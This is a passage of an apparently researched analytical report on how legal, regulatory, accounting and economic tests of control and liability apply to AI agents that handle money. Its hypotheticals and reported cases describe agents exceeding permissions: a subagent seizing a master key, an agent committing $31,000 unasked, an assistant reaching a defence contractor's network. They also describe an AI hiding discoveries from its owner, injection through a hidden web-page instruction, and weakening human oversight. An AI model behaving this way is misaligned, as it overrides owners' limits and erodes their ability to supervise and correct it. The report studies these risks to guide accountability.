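| **Off-chain** | | |
| Custody of assets, or a role in signing for them | Ines | No person |
| Running the website or app through which people use the service | P, if Ines uses its app | Quay, if customers reach X through its site |
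| A company that employs the developers, holds the rights or pays the bills | P and Harbour | Quay, if it pays for X |
| Control of development or essential infrastructure | P | Quay or its provider |
| Control of branding and public messages | Harbour, if O deals in its name | Quay, if X deals in its name |

For O, the indicators suggest that both Ines and P are controllers. FATF allows for several controllers, and having more of them doesn't reduce anyone's duties. For X, the lack of a key matters much less than it did in property law. Quay probably has sufficient influence if it can rewrite X's instructions or switch X off, even though it can't spend the $800.

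FATF does not weight the indicators or set a threshold for control. It calls them indicative and lets countries choose their own criteria, and the report is non-binding. One regulator could therefore decide that Quay's power to switch X off is enough to establish control, while another could treat it as a safety feature, because FATF accepts that openly disclosed emergency powers may not amount to control.

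FATF then sorts arrangements into three categories. In "centralised" ones, regulators can identify who has control. In others, someone has control but regulators can't readily find out who. In "truly decentralised" arrangements, nobody has control or sufficient influence. The standards cover only the first two categories.

O would be centralised, and so would X if Quay could direct it. If an anonymous person had deployed X and was still sending it instructions, X would have a controller whom nobody could name. X would count as truly decentralised only if no person could direct, change, stop or otherwise significantly influence it. It is a little unsettling that an AI agent could fit this last category, which was designed for programs with fixed rules, because an agent can change its suppliers, its prices or its whole line of business without anybody voting on it.

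When nobody controls an arrangement, FATF advises regulators to work through the businesses around it, such as exchanges, websites and stablecoin issuers. This approach would be practical with X because X has to deal with other businesses to spend its money.

The standards apply only to people who provide financial services to others as a business, and Harbour doesn't do this. The indicators are therefore useful here for finding controllers, but they don't show that Ines or Quay needs a licence.

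Even in DeFi, regulators have made little use of the test. Of 142 jurisdictions that answered a FATF survey in 2026, 132 had not identified any arrangement in their territory that the standards covered. Four had licensing or registration requirements for such arrangements, and two had licensed or registered at least one.

One American case shows why regulators look past the formal structure. The founders of bZeroX transferred control of its trading software to the Ooki DAO, an organisation run by token holders' votes, and told users that this would help them avoid regulation. But the founders kept tokens that let them propose changes and vote on them. In June 2023 a federal judge held that the DAO was a "person" under commodities law and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. Nobody appeared to defend it, so the ruling is a weak precedent. Still, a company that says it has handed everything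 over to an AI agent would deserve the same suspicion, at least until somebody checks who can change the agent's instructions.

FATF also warns that delegated votes can concentrate control. Small token holders often let somebody else vote for them. Suppose ten companies each had 6% of the votes in a DeFi service, and all ten let agents run by provider P vote for them. Each company's stake would look harmless, but P might be able to influence 60% of the votes. Percentages would matter in this chain of agents, and a regulator would have to add them up at the provider.

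### When an AI runs the company

An AI agent could also sit inside an ordinary company and make all its decisions. The Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, has set out four scenarios:

1. A human controls the company but uses AI to invent a false identity and register it.
2. A human controls the company and AI automates its registration.
3. A human registers the company but lets only AI control it.
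4. AI both registers and controls the company.

The first two add speed and better forgeries to problems registries already have, such as nominees who lend their names to hidden owners. In the other two, there may be no human controller to find. The Tax Justice Network leaves out programs that follow fixed rules, because the person who wrote the rules still determines what happens. But if a founder with no technical knowledge paid for an AI system that even its developers can't predict or control, the founder might own the company without having any real influence over it.

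Whether the last scenario is legally possible depends on the type of company. A Delaware corporation must have human directors. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes a more promising route through the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. Someone forms an LLC, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever an AI system decides, and then leaves. Under a uniform law that states can adopt, such a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Fagan argues that the founders may be able to opt out. New York allows 180 days or another period set in the company's agreement. It is uncertain whether courts would let a company use these provisions to operate indefinitely without humans.

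Ownership chains that lead to no human are not entirely new. The Tax Justice Network gives the example of John, who sets up Company A, which sets up and owns Company B. John then transfers his shares in A to B. Each company now owns the other, so multiplying shareholdings along the chain never leads to a human. An investigator looking for control by other means would still find John, because he manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts, but might find nobody if an AI agent did those jobs.

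In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel, the Tax Justice Network's lead researcher on beneficial ownership, proposes that every company have at least one human who is involved and can be held liable. Officials would check this in person when the company was formed and whenever it changed hands, since an AI agent could otherwise buy an existing company. Knobel would suspend online registration until there was a reliable way to detect fakes. The EU would first have to change its law, which requires member countries to offer online registration for at least some companies.

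Requiring a human to show a passport at a police station would make it harder for an AI agent to get a company without anyone noticing. But that human might be a student paid $200 for the trip. The registry would then have somebody to blame but be no closer to finding who could stop the AI.

### Should anyone who benefits count?

The Tax Justice Network's other proposal is to define beneficial owners to include any human who benefits in some way, especially financially, from a company run by AI. Colombia already counts benefits such as the right to receive dividends. Registries might also have to collect information about companies' bank accounts and payments. The Network reasons that people will mostly use such companies to enrich themselves, so somebody will receive the money even if nobody gives orders. That person could also be held liable for harm the company caused.

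For a typical fraud, this seems right. If someone set up X, lost the ability to control it, and still received $3,000 from it every week, those payments would be an investigator's best lead.

Read literally, the proposal would also cover people who receive money but have no part in the decisions. Suppose X sends 10% of its earnings to a children's hospital and divides the rest among 1,000 randomly chosen wallets. The 1,000 recipients and the hospital's patients all benefit, but none of them can stop X, and some may not know where the money came from.

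It would also include Ana. She is entitled to her share of any dividend the holding company pays, but Ben can outvote her on everything. Listing her in a register seems reasonable, since it is a small burden on her and might help someone trace money. Making her liable for what O did would be much harsher.

Existing rules limit the problem in different ways. The EU's threshold excludes people with small rights to profits, but it includes a passive investor with 30% of the profits and no say in the business. FATF's DeFi report, by contrast, doesn't count widely distributed returns, such as a rise in a token's price, as a significant economic benefit if the people receiving them have no control or influence. Accountants require both power over a business and a return from it.

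A benefit test can also miss the person who controls the agent. Someone might release an agent to ruin a competitor and never receive any money from it. Or the agent might spend everything it earned on more computing power, leaving no human recipient. Investigators therefore have good reason to look into anyone the agent pays, but the payment is poor evidence that the person controls anything.

### A company designed for AI managers

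In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) prefer designing a company for AI managers to trying to keep AIs out of management. They imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the user's network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Several of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

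Their answer is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It would work like this:

1. The human owners register the company and disclose that they own it. A later sale takes effect only once it is publicly recorded.
2. An AI manager receives the company's master key, with which it can spend money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits.
3. The manager gives its subagents tokens with narrower powers, such as making purchases of up to $100, and can cancel them.
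4. A bank or supplier checks that a token is valid and covers the transaction. It doesn't need to know which AI system is using it.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the token back to the master key, the company and its owners.

Much of this resembles how Harbour already works, except that O would have the master key and Ines would just be one of the owners. But the legal effect would be different, because anything an AI system did with the company's credentials would be the company's own act, and the company couldn't object that a subagent had exceeded its powers. If S2 took the master key from the backup and bought printers for $100,000, Harbour would apparently have bought them. This would benefit the seller and give Harbour a good reason to move the backup.

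The owners would normally have limited liability, so they could lose what they had put into the company but not their other assets. Arbel and colleagues argue that courts could still hold an owner liable if the owner gave the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or personally ordered the harm. They are open to stricter rules if these exceptions don't work.

An A-corp always has an owner on record, but that owner may not be able to control the AI. Arbel and colleagues accept this, and want the law to influence the AI managers directly. Whatever an AI system's goals are, it needs money and computing power to pursue them. A manager that might lose these in a lawsuit would have a reason to obey the law and choose its subagents carefully. Companies with careless managers would eventually run out of money.

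The argument is plausible for an AI system with long-term plans. It is weaker for one that could achieve its goal with a single harmful act and had no use for the money afterwards. Bankruptcy might also come too late to protect anyone. The public record of owners would be only as reliable as the identity checks behind it, since an A-corp could list a false owner, as an ordinary company can. The United States would have to demand far more from A-corps than it now does from other companies.

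### AI without an owner

Agents may also end up outside any company, with no identifiable owner. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that if an AI agent creates another agent without being told to, nobody owns the new one. Its earnings might then go untaxed, which would give it an advantage over human workers and over agents with owners.

Fagan thinks ordinary property law can supply an owner. In his main example, a company called Parent builds Orphan AI to look for gaps between existing patents, and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI withholds some of its discoveries, creates another AI tool and sets up a company, Orphan, Inc., to sell medical software based on those discoveries. Fagan has to assume that the law has changed to let Orphan, Inc. exist without human owners.

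Fagan would give Orphan, Inc. to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of one thing also owns another closely connected to it, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Parent would own the company even if it had never controlled Orphan AI or known what the AI was doing. Fagan argues that companies would invest less in useful AI if they could lose whatever it went on to create.

Accession works well for Harbour. O started S1 and S2, so Harbour would own any rights in them and anything they earned. If S1 started another agent without telling anyone, Harbour would own that too. X and its earnings would similarly belong to Quay.

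If nobody can trace an AI system to its creator, Fagan would assign ownership based on where the system is running. If it is on a private server that outsiders can't use, he would usually give it to the server's owner, because it probably came from there. If it is on a public cloud service, he would apply the rule for wild animals and give it to whoever captured it first, which means gaining decrypted access and taking custody of it. The new owner would then be responsible for its taxes and liabilities.

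This rule identifies an owner by first finding a controller, the reverse of the search banks carry out. It would reward people for breaking into AI systems, and they might not look very hard for the original owner first. A creator who had hidden their connection to a system could also "capture" it later and appear to be its rescuer. The rule would need a way to hold that creator responsible for what the system did before the capture.

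Capturing X also has to be worth the expense. If X had no traceable owner, nobody would spend $10,000 breaking into its wallet for $800, especially if X came with unpaid debts. Fagan suggests that governments or charities could offer bounties in such cases. X could still keep trading until someone took control of it.

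## Economic tests of who decides and who bears the result

Identifying an AI agent's owner does not establish who makes its decisions. Economists have long studied this problem in companies, where shareholders own the business but managers make most of the decisions. Accountants also face it when they decide which companies to include in a group's accounts.

### The right to decide whatever is left

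No contract covers everything. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) give the example of a publisher that orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer. The publisher later learns that another print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't mention one, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call the powers that a contract lists "specific rights". The power to decide everything else about an asset is the residual control right, which they more or less equate with ownership.

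Ines's instructions to O have the same kind of gaps. She can list suppliers and spending limits, but she may not foresee a supplier offering 10% off for paying a year in advance. O might be the first to decide whether to accept. But Ines can overrule O, rewrite its instructions or cancel its key, so she has the residual control right over the wallet, which she exercises on Harbour's behalf.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) reduces this right to the power to exclude other people from the asset. For example, the owner of a building decides who may enter it. Ines has almost exactly this power because she can cancel every key, whether or not she understands O's decisions.

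Hart and Moore argue that whoever controls an asset also has some control over the people who need it. Workers who can't do their jobs without a machine have a reason to please whoever can lock them out of it. O may not have such a reason, because it might not care whether it keeps its key.

An owner can also dismiss one worker and keep the others, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Ines can cancel S1's key and leave O's key working. She can't remove X from Quay's business, so if she dislikes how X behaves, she has to stop buying from Quay. P, another supplier, owns the servers that O runs on. Unless its contract with Harbour covers software updates, P decides when to make them. Harbour therefore has residual control of the money, while P has residual control of the machines that run the agent spending it.

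*Assets, Attributes, and Ownership*, a paper from Copenhagen Business School, objects that this theory implicitly assumes perfect enforcement of residual rights. In practice, policing an asset costs money, and other people may capture parts of it. For example, Harbour has every right to the $100,000, but S2 could use its access to the backup key to take it.

The theory is also hard to apply to the $800. If Quay owns X, Quay presumably has the residual right to decide what X does. But only X can exclude others from the wallet, and X can't hold a legal right.

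### Who should decide whether an agent may log in?

A contract between a website and its customer might not mention AI agents, so somebody has to decide whether the customer can use one. Hart and Moore use an example to show why it matters who decides. A yacht's chef can learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100. The skill would be worth 240 to one rich passenger and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the passenger. An equal split among the three gives the chef 80, so learning isn't worthwhile. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper and split the gain with the passenger alone. The chef then gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

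Economists call the first outcome a hold-up, because the skipper's power to block the deal later discourages the chef from investing now. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply this idea to a user, the provider of an AI agent and a platform, such as a shopping site. Each of them invests before bargaining. The user sets up tasks for the agent, the provider adapts it to the site, and the platform builds its security. They then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. Zhang and Xu compare three rules:

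- **Platform control:** The platform can block any agent, so the user and provider can achieve nothing with the agent unless the platform agrees.
- **User control:** The user has a protected right to use an agent. The user and provider can now achieve something without the platform's cooperation. Each of their shares rises by a sixth of that value, and the platform's share falls by a third of it.
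- **Certified delegation:** An agent that meets a published risk standard gets the same protection as under user control. The platform can block any other agent.

The model represents the expected harm from an agent as K = 0.15/(1 + 2i), where i is the provider's investment. The best standard in the main simulation capped expected harm at 0.0305, so the provider had to invest at least (0.15/0.0305 − 1)/2 = 1.96.

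| Rule | Provider's investment | Welfare lost, compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.5% |

Some of the other figures Zhang and Xu print with these results don't add up to their welfare totals, but solving the model again from its stated formulas gives nearly the same losses.

The user's right to use an agent recovers only two percentage points of the loss. The larger improvement comes from making the provider invest more, but it depends on a questionable simplification. The model has only one kind of investment, which makes an agent both safer and better at its job, so a stricter safety standard also produces a more capable agent. In a simulation loosely modelled on Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, and scaled to an assumed $50 billion a year, the agent's better performance was worth $3.73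 billion and the reduction in risk only $0.05 billion. In reality, a provider could meet much of a safety standard by keeping better logs, which wouldn't make its agent more capable.

Zhang and Xu chose the model's values to illustrate the mechanism and didn't estimate them from any real market. Certification did best in 13 of the 14 variations they tried, but in the main simulation it beat both other rules only when the standard fell within about 17% of the range they tested. The best standard required more investment than the provider would make voluntarily, so somebody might have to subsidise that investment.

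The model supports the argument that an unconditional veto discourages investment in agents, but it is poor evidence for how much certification would help. It also does not determine who should certify agents. Zhang and Xu point out that a platform knows its own systems best but could use safety requirements to keep out rivals. They prefer independent auditors under public oversight when the platform competes with the agents it would certify.

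Certification wouldn't replace the user's permission. If O gave S1 the login for Harbour's packaging wholesaler against Ines's instructions, S1 would have no protected right to use the account, however safe S1 was.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss may have all the formal authority and still approve nearly everything a better-informed subordinate proposes.

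Their model has a principal, an agent and several possible projects, which look identical until somebody investigates.

1. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e.
2. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposes.
3. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite. The principal approves it because she expects it to be better than nothing.
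4. If neither is informed, they do nothing, because at least one of the projects would be very bad.

The agent has real authority in the third step, so its probability is:

(1 − E)e

Suppose Ines examines one payment in 20, chosen at random, and learns everything relevant about it. Then E = 0.05. If O is informed 90% of the time, it has real authority with this probability:

(1 − 0.05) × 0.9 = 0.855

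O therefore decides 85.5% of the time and Ines 5%, even though Ines has kept all her formal authority. In the other 9.5% of cases, neither knows enough and Harbour buys nothing.

This arrangement might suit Harbour well. Suppose the best purchase is worth $100 to Harbour and O's favourite is worth $80 on average. Harbour can expect 0.9 × $80 = $72 if Ines doesn't investigate and $100 if she does. Investigating therefore gains Harbour $28, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than $28 worth of her time. If O improved until it was always informed and its favourite was worth $95, investigating would gain Harbour only $5. A better agent tends to get more real authority because checking it is less worthwhile.

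Aghion and Tirole argue that checking also discourages human subordinates, who put less effort into finding good projects if they expect the boss to overrule them. O may not lose motivation in this way. If it doesn't, Ines has a reason to check O more often than she would check an employee.

Aghion and Tirole's model covers choices where nobody knows in advance which option is best. They distinguish these from cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better.

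The share of payments examined can also differ from the share of money examined. Suppose Harbour makes 100 payments, five of $2,000 and 95 of $50. If Ines examines the five large payments instead of a random five, she still examines 5% of the payments, but 68% of the money.

### One more level

Aghion and Tirole left longer hierarchies to later research. We can add S1 if we assume that S1 proposes each payment to O, which passes a proposal on to Ines. Whoever is informed at the highest level decides, and anyone uninformed approves what comes from below. We also assume that each party's chance of being informed is independent of the others'. If S1 is informed with probability s, its chance of having real authority is:

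(1 − E)(1 − e)s

Let s be 0.9. The result depends heavily on whether O investigates for itself or mostly relies on S1.

| Who decides | O informed 90% of the time | O informed 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5% | 5% |
| O | 85.5% | 19% |
| S1 | 8.55% | 68.4% |
| Nobody, so Harbour buys nothing | 0.95% | 7.6% |

Ines examines the same number of payments in both cases and might not notice the difference. If O starts leaving the work to S1, most of the real authority moves to an agent she may never have instructed, even though the keys don't change.

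The independence assumption could easily be wrong, because O and S1 may run on the same model and miss the same facts, or Ines might check more carefully when O seems unsure. The percentages are therefore only illustrative, but an auditor could estimate something similar from Harbour's records by counting how often each party changed or rejected a proposal. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to fail.

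### The accounting test

Accountants combine the power to decide with a stake in the result. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), usually called IFRS 10, determines when one company must include another in its accounts. An investor controls a company only if it has all three of the following:

1. **Power.** The investor has existing rights that let it direct the activities with a significant effect on the company's returns.
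2. **Variable returns.** The investor gains or loses depending on how the company performs.
3. **A link between them.** The investor can use its power to affect its own returns.

The third requirement separates people who decide for themselves from those who decide for others. A fund manager may choose every investment and earn a fee that rises with the fund's value, yet still act mainly for the investors. IFRS 10 calls such a manager an agent and treats the manager's powers as belonging to the principal.

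Australia's accounting standards board (AASB) gives the same detailed guidance in its *Appendix B*. To decide whether a fund manager is an agent, an accountant normally has to consider how much freedom the manager has, what rights other people have, how the manager is paid, and what other stake the manager has in the fund. But if a single party can remove the manager without cause, that alone makes the manager an agent, because the manager's decisions then stand only as long as that party accepts them.

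A right to remove a manager only for breach of contract is much weaker than a right to remove one for any reason. It protects investors against misconduct but gives them no say over ordinary decisions. A right that several investors must exercise together isn't conclusive either, because they might not agree.

IFRS 10 applies to control of companies and similar entities, so it doesn't formally cover a wallet, but we can apply its test by treating the wallet as if it were a small company. Harbour controls the wallet because it has power over it through Ines, gains or loses from what the wallet buys, and can use its power to affect the result. O makes many of the decisions but keeps none of the returns, and it is only an agent because Ines can remove it for any reason or none.

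If P charged Harbour an ordinary fee, it would be at most an agent. If P instead chose O's trades, kept half the profits, and could lose the job only for breach of contract, it would look much more like a principal, although Harbour would still own the money.

X fails the test because it doesn't keep any returns from the $800. Quay probably gains or loses from how X uses the money, but it may lack power. Quay might be able to switch X off without cause, but nobody else could then operate the wallet. Under the AASB's guidance, a removal right may not count if no other manager can take over. If Quay can rewrite X's instructions and X follows them, Quay controls the wallet. Otherwise, X has the practical power and Quay has the returns, so nobody meets all three requirements.

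### What if nobody notices in time?

A right to remove an agent may be of very little use to someone who is asleep when the agent empties the account. This is a serious objection to Hart and Moore's test, but a less serious one to the accounting test in IFRS 10, which counts a right only if its holder has the practical ability to use it. The AASB lists a lack of necessary information as one possible barrier, and the right must also be usable when decisions need to be made.

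In one of the AASB's examples, a majority shareholder must wait 30 days for a meeting before changing a company's policies. The shareholder still has power, because nobody else can change the policies sooner. A power that took 30 days to use would be useless to Harbour, because O needs only 20 days to spend everything.

The most O can spend is roughly its daily limit multiplied by the number of days before Ines acts. If she checks the wallet every evening, O can spend about $5,000 before she cancels its key, compared with $35,000 if she checks once a week. Either way, her right to remove O protects most of the money. It gives her almost no protection against S2, which could empty the wallet in a single payment.

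Random checks have a similar weakness. Suppose O keeps paying $100 for a worthless service, and Ines would recognise the problem in any payment she examined. If she examines each payment with 5% probability, she has about an even chance of catching the problem within 14 payments, by which time Harbour has lost $1,400, and a 90% chance within 45 payments. But if O wastes $5,000 in one payment, there is a 95% chance that she doesn't examine it.

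Under the accounting test, it also doesn't matter whether the holder of a right is likely to use it. In another example from the IFRS Foundation, an investor has power because it can appoint and remove a company's managers, even if it has never done so. If Ines receives an alert for every payment and never opens one, Harbour still controls the wallet under this test, although O has nearly all the real authority in Aghion and Tirole's terms. The objection therefore shows that a party can have control in the accounting sense without supervising anything, but not that Harbour lacks such control.

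More agents can make supervision harder even if Ines is conscientious. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with more subordinates tends to learn less about each one's work, and that an urgent decision leaves less time to investigate. Suppose Ines can examine ten payments a day. If there are 200 payments a day, she can examine one in 20. If O starts enough subagents to raise that to 2,000, she can examine one in 200.

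Even when Ines notices a mistake, correcting it may cost too much. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can stop a project afterwards, at a cost. The principal intervenes only if she would lose more by letting the project continue than by stopping it. If S1 should never have paid Quay the $800, but recovering it would cost Harbour $1,000, Ines will probably let the payment stand. She can cancel S1's key to prevent another such payment, but S1 has effectively decided how the $800 was spent.

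## Which test works for liability

If S1 pays for goods that never arrive, someone other than S1 has to bear the loss, because US courts can't make software pay damages (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). A test of control is therefore useful for liability only if it identifies a person or company, preferably one that can pay.

People also need to predict the result before anything goes wrong, so they can buy insurance or turn down the deal. Afterwards, a court has to be able to apply the test with whatever evidence survives. The cost should fall on whoever could best have prevented the loss, because that gives them a reason to prevent the next one. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit similarly asks which human or company was in the best position to prevent the harm when an AI agent causes it.

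| Test | Leads to someone who can pay? | Predictable beforehand? | Provable afterwards? | Puts the cost on whoever could prevent the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Usually, if a known person gave out the key | Yes | Yes, from logs | Sometimes |
| Reach | Leads to too many people | No | Partly | Sometimes |
| Empowerment and POWER | No, unless applied to a person | No | Rarely | Sometimes |
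| Right of control | Yes | Mostly | Usually, from contracts and instructions | Often |
| Where the software runs | Usually | Not if the user doesn't know where that is | Yes, from server records | Rarely |
| Factual control | Not if only software has the key | Mostly | Sometimes | Often |
| Beneficial ownership | To a human, but limited liability usually protects shareholders | Yes | If the records are honest | Sometimes |
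| Benefit | Only if someone gained | No | From payment records | Rarely |
| Residual control right | Yes, normally the owner | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Real authority | Often leads to the agent | No | From approval records | Sometimes |

The right of control does best overall, along with the closely related residual control right. Its main weakness is that the person entitled to give an agent orders may know much less about it than the company that built it. Reach does badly because five parties had a possible route to Harbour's $100,000, and it would be absurd to hold all of them liable for a theft that only one carried out.

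Existing law applies different tests for liability depending on whether the money left a bank account, a card or a crypto wallet, and on whether its owner is a consumer or a business.

### When an agent empties a bank account

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, give American consumers some protection against unauthorised transfers. A customer who reports one within two days loses at most $50, according to Backbase's *AI in banking*. After that the maximum rises to $500, and a customer who ignores an unauthorised transfer on a statement for more than 60 days can lose everything a thief takes from then on.

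A transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. It does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave that person the means of access, such as a card and its PIN. If Maria lends her nephew her debit card to withdraw $50 and he takes $500, the bank owes her nothing. His later withdrawals count as unauthorised only once she has told the bank that he may no longer use the card.

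An AI agent doesn't literally fit this exception, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. But that probably won't help a customer whose agent makes a mistake. Suppose Maria gives an agent her bank login, and it sends $900 to the wrong company. If a court treats the agent as her tool, she made the transfer herself. If it instead treats the agent's provider as the person who made the transfer, she gave that provider the means of access. Either way, the bank owes her nothing, though she may be able to get the money back from the company.

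Maria's position is much better if a hacker steals the login from the provider's servers. The hacker is a person, has no authority, and didn't get the login from her, so the $50 limit should apply if she reports the theft in time. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, carelessness doesn't increase a customer's liability, even if she wrote her PIN on the card, so Maria shouldn't owe more if the bank objects that she was careless to share her login.

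Liability is less clear if the hacker never gets the login but tricks the agent into paying by hiding an instruction in a web page. Maria's own tool made the transfer, but on the hacker's instruction, so a court could reasonably decide that either Maria or the hacker started it.

Citi (2026) takes a harder line in its online user agreement, which gained a section on third-party AI agents in November. The agreement warns customers against using such agents. If a customer gives an agent a login anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, even if it conflicts with the customer's instructions. If the login leaks to other people or agents, Citi treats their actions as authorised too. It accepts no duty to investigate and leaves customers to monitor their agents. These terms don't apply to AI tools that Citi provides through its website or app.

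Citi may not be able to enforce all of these terms. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let customers sign away their rights under it, so the clause on leaks probably wouldn't defeat Maria's claim after the hack. Citi's agreement also makes its rule on agents' mistakes subject to applicable law.

Other banks have made similar changes. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that PNC changed its terms and Citizens emailed customers a similar warning in the same week as Citi's update. The banks reportedly won't reverse payments started by automated assistants, even mistaken ones. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announces a clause on third-party AI tools that took effect on 24 November.

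Banks haven't settled the question among themselves. In October, Bank of America was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments the agents authorise, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). The bank also wanted a human to approve money leaving an account. By December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' liability terms were unfair (*Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, PYMNTS, 2026).

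Citi has in effect turned the credential test into a liability rule, under which whoever gave out the login is liable for whatever is done with it. The rule is predictable, and liability under it is very easy to prove. But it gives the bank little reason to stop an unusual transfer made overnight, when its fraud systems are running and the customer is asleep.

The exemption for Citi's own tools is also hard to justify on the basis of control, since a customer may have no more influence over Citi's agent than over anyone else's. A better justification is that Citi chose those tools and can fix them. By the same reasoning, other providers would have to pay for some of their agents' mistakes.

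Harbour would have less protection than Maria, because Regulation E covers only accounts for personal, family or household use. Citi's business customers accept responsibility for unauthorised access with their credentials, whether by employees or third parties. For business wire transfers, Article 4A of the UCC usually leaves the loss with the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Under Citi's agreement, customers accept that its procedures are commercially reasonable. Harbour's stablecoins aren't in a bank account, so it has no bank to ask for a refund.

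### What card mandates change

Credit cards come under a different US law, the Truth in Lending Act, which caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. Use by someone other than the cardholder counts as unauthorised only if that person had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit.

Apparent authority can make people liable for more than this rule suggests. Suppose Maria gives an agent her credit card and a $200 limit, and it spends $900 at a shop. She might owe the full $900, because handing over a card can lead a shop to believe that whoever uses it may spend freely. A signed mandate showing the $200 limit would give her a much better argument against owing the full amount.

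A mandate is still only evidence, but it becomes more valuable when a card company promises to act on it. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes a system that checks agents' purchases against what the user verifiably wanted, and an extension of the company's purchase protection to those purchases. Even so, a mandate for a $5,000 family holiday wouldn't show that the agent had picked the wrong weekend unless it included the dates.

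### Carelessness, defects and the excuse of autonomy

Outside these payment rules, most claims depend on negligence or product liability. Frankfurt Kurnit expects negligence to become a dominant basis for claims about AI agents because it adapts easily to different facts. A court can ask whether a company took reasonable care in choosing its supplier, testing the agent, monitoring it and responding when something went wrong. Ines would have trouble showing reasonable care because S2 could read a backup of the master key.

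A negligence test tends to put the cost of a loss on whoever could have prevented it, but it is less predictable than a bank's terms because the standard of reasonable care will change as companies learn more about agents. Supervision that seems normal this year could look careless in two years.

In a product liability claim, the customer might argue that P designed O badly because O didn't require human approval for large payments, or that P failed to warn about a known risk. But American courts generally don't allow strict product liability claims for purely financial losses, so Harbour might have to prove that P was careless or broke its contract.

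The European Union's revised product liability directive has a similar gap. It counts software and AI systems as products and applies to those placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. But only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, including injury, property damage and the loss of personal data. A family whose agent wiped its photo collection might get compensation for the cost of restoring it. Harbour could not use the directive to recover its $100,000.

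In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Liability for financial losses such as Harbour's therefore still depends mostly on each country's own law.

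Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that they can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. In a Californian lawsuit over the empty wallet, P couldn't use S2's autonomy as a defense, but it could argue that Ines was partly at fault because of the backup.

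This statute may also limit any rule that frees a user from liability because the agent was on a frolic. A company relying on such a rule in court would come very close to arguing that the AI had acted by itself.

### Sorting losses by how the agent went wrong

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes choosing among these rules based on how the person and the agent were working together when the harmful step occurred.

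| What was happening | Example | Who should pay, according to Yao |
|---|---|---|
| A person used AI as a simple tool | Editing text | The maker if the tool was defective; otherwise ordinary rules apply |
| The agent chose how to pursue the user's goal | An agent bought an expensive sponsorship to get its user into a conference | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the method |
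| A person followed the AI's advice | Lawyers filed court cases that ChatGPT had invented | Mainly the lawyers if the system had warned them; the developer too if it hid the uncertainty |
| The agent drifted into a goal nobody gave it | A companion chatbot began encouraging self-harm | The developer, even without carelessness |

Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay, and spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access to Davos shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment. But if Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unlimited power to make payments, he might share the blame.

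A court would classify the harmful step by asking four questions about the agent's log:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
3. Was the act within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Was the act high-risk, for example because nobody could undo it, and did the agent proceed without confirmation?

The second question matters most for S2. Suppose O told S2 to reduce Harbour's cloud-storage bill. If S2 took the master key to buy a discounted ten-year storage plan, it would still be recognisably pursuing that goal, though in a terrible way. If it sent the money to a stranger for reasons unrelated to storage, Yao would call this drift and make the developer strictly liable.

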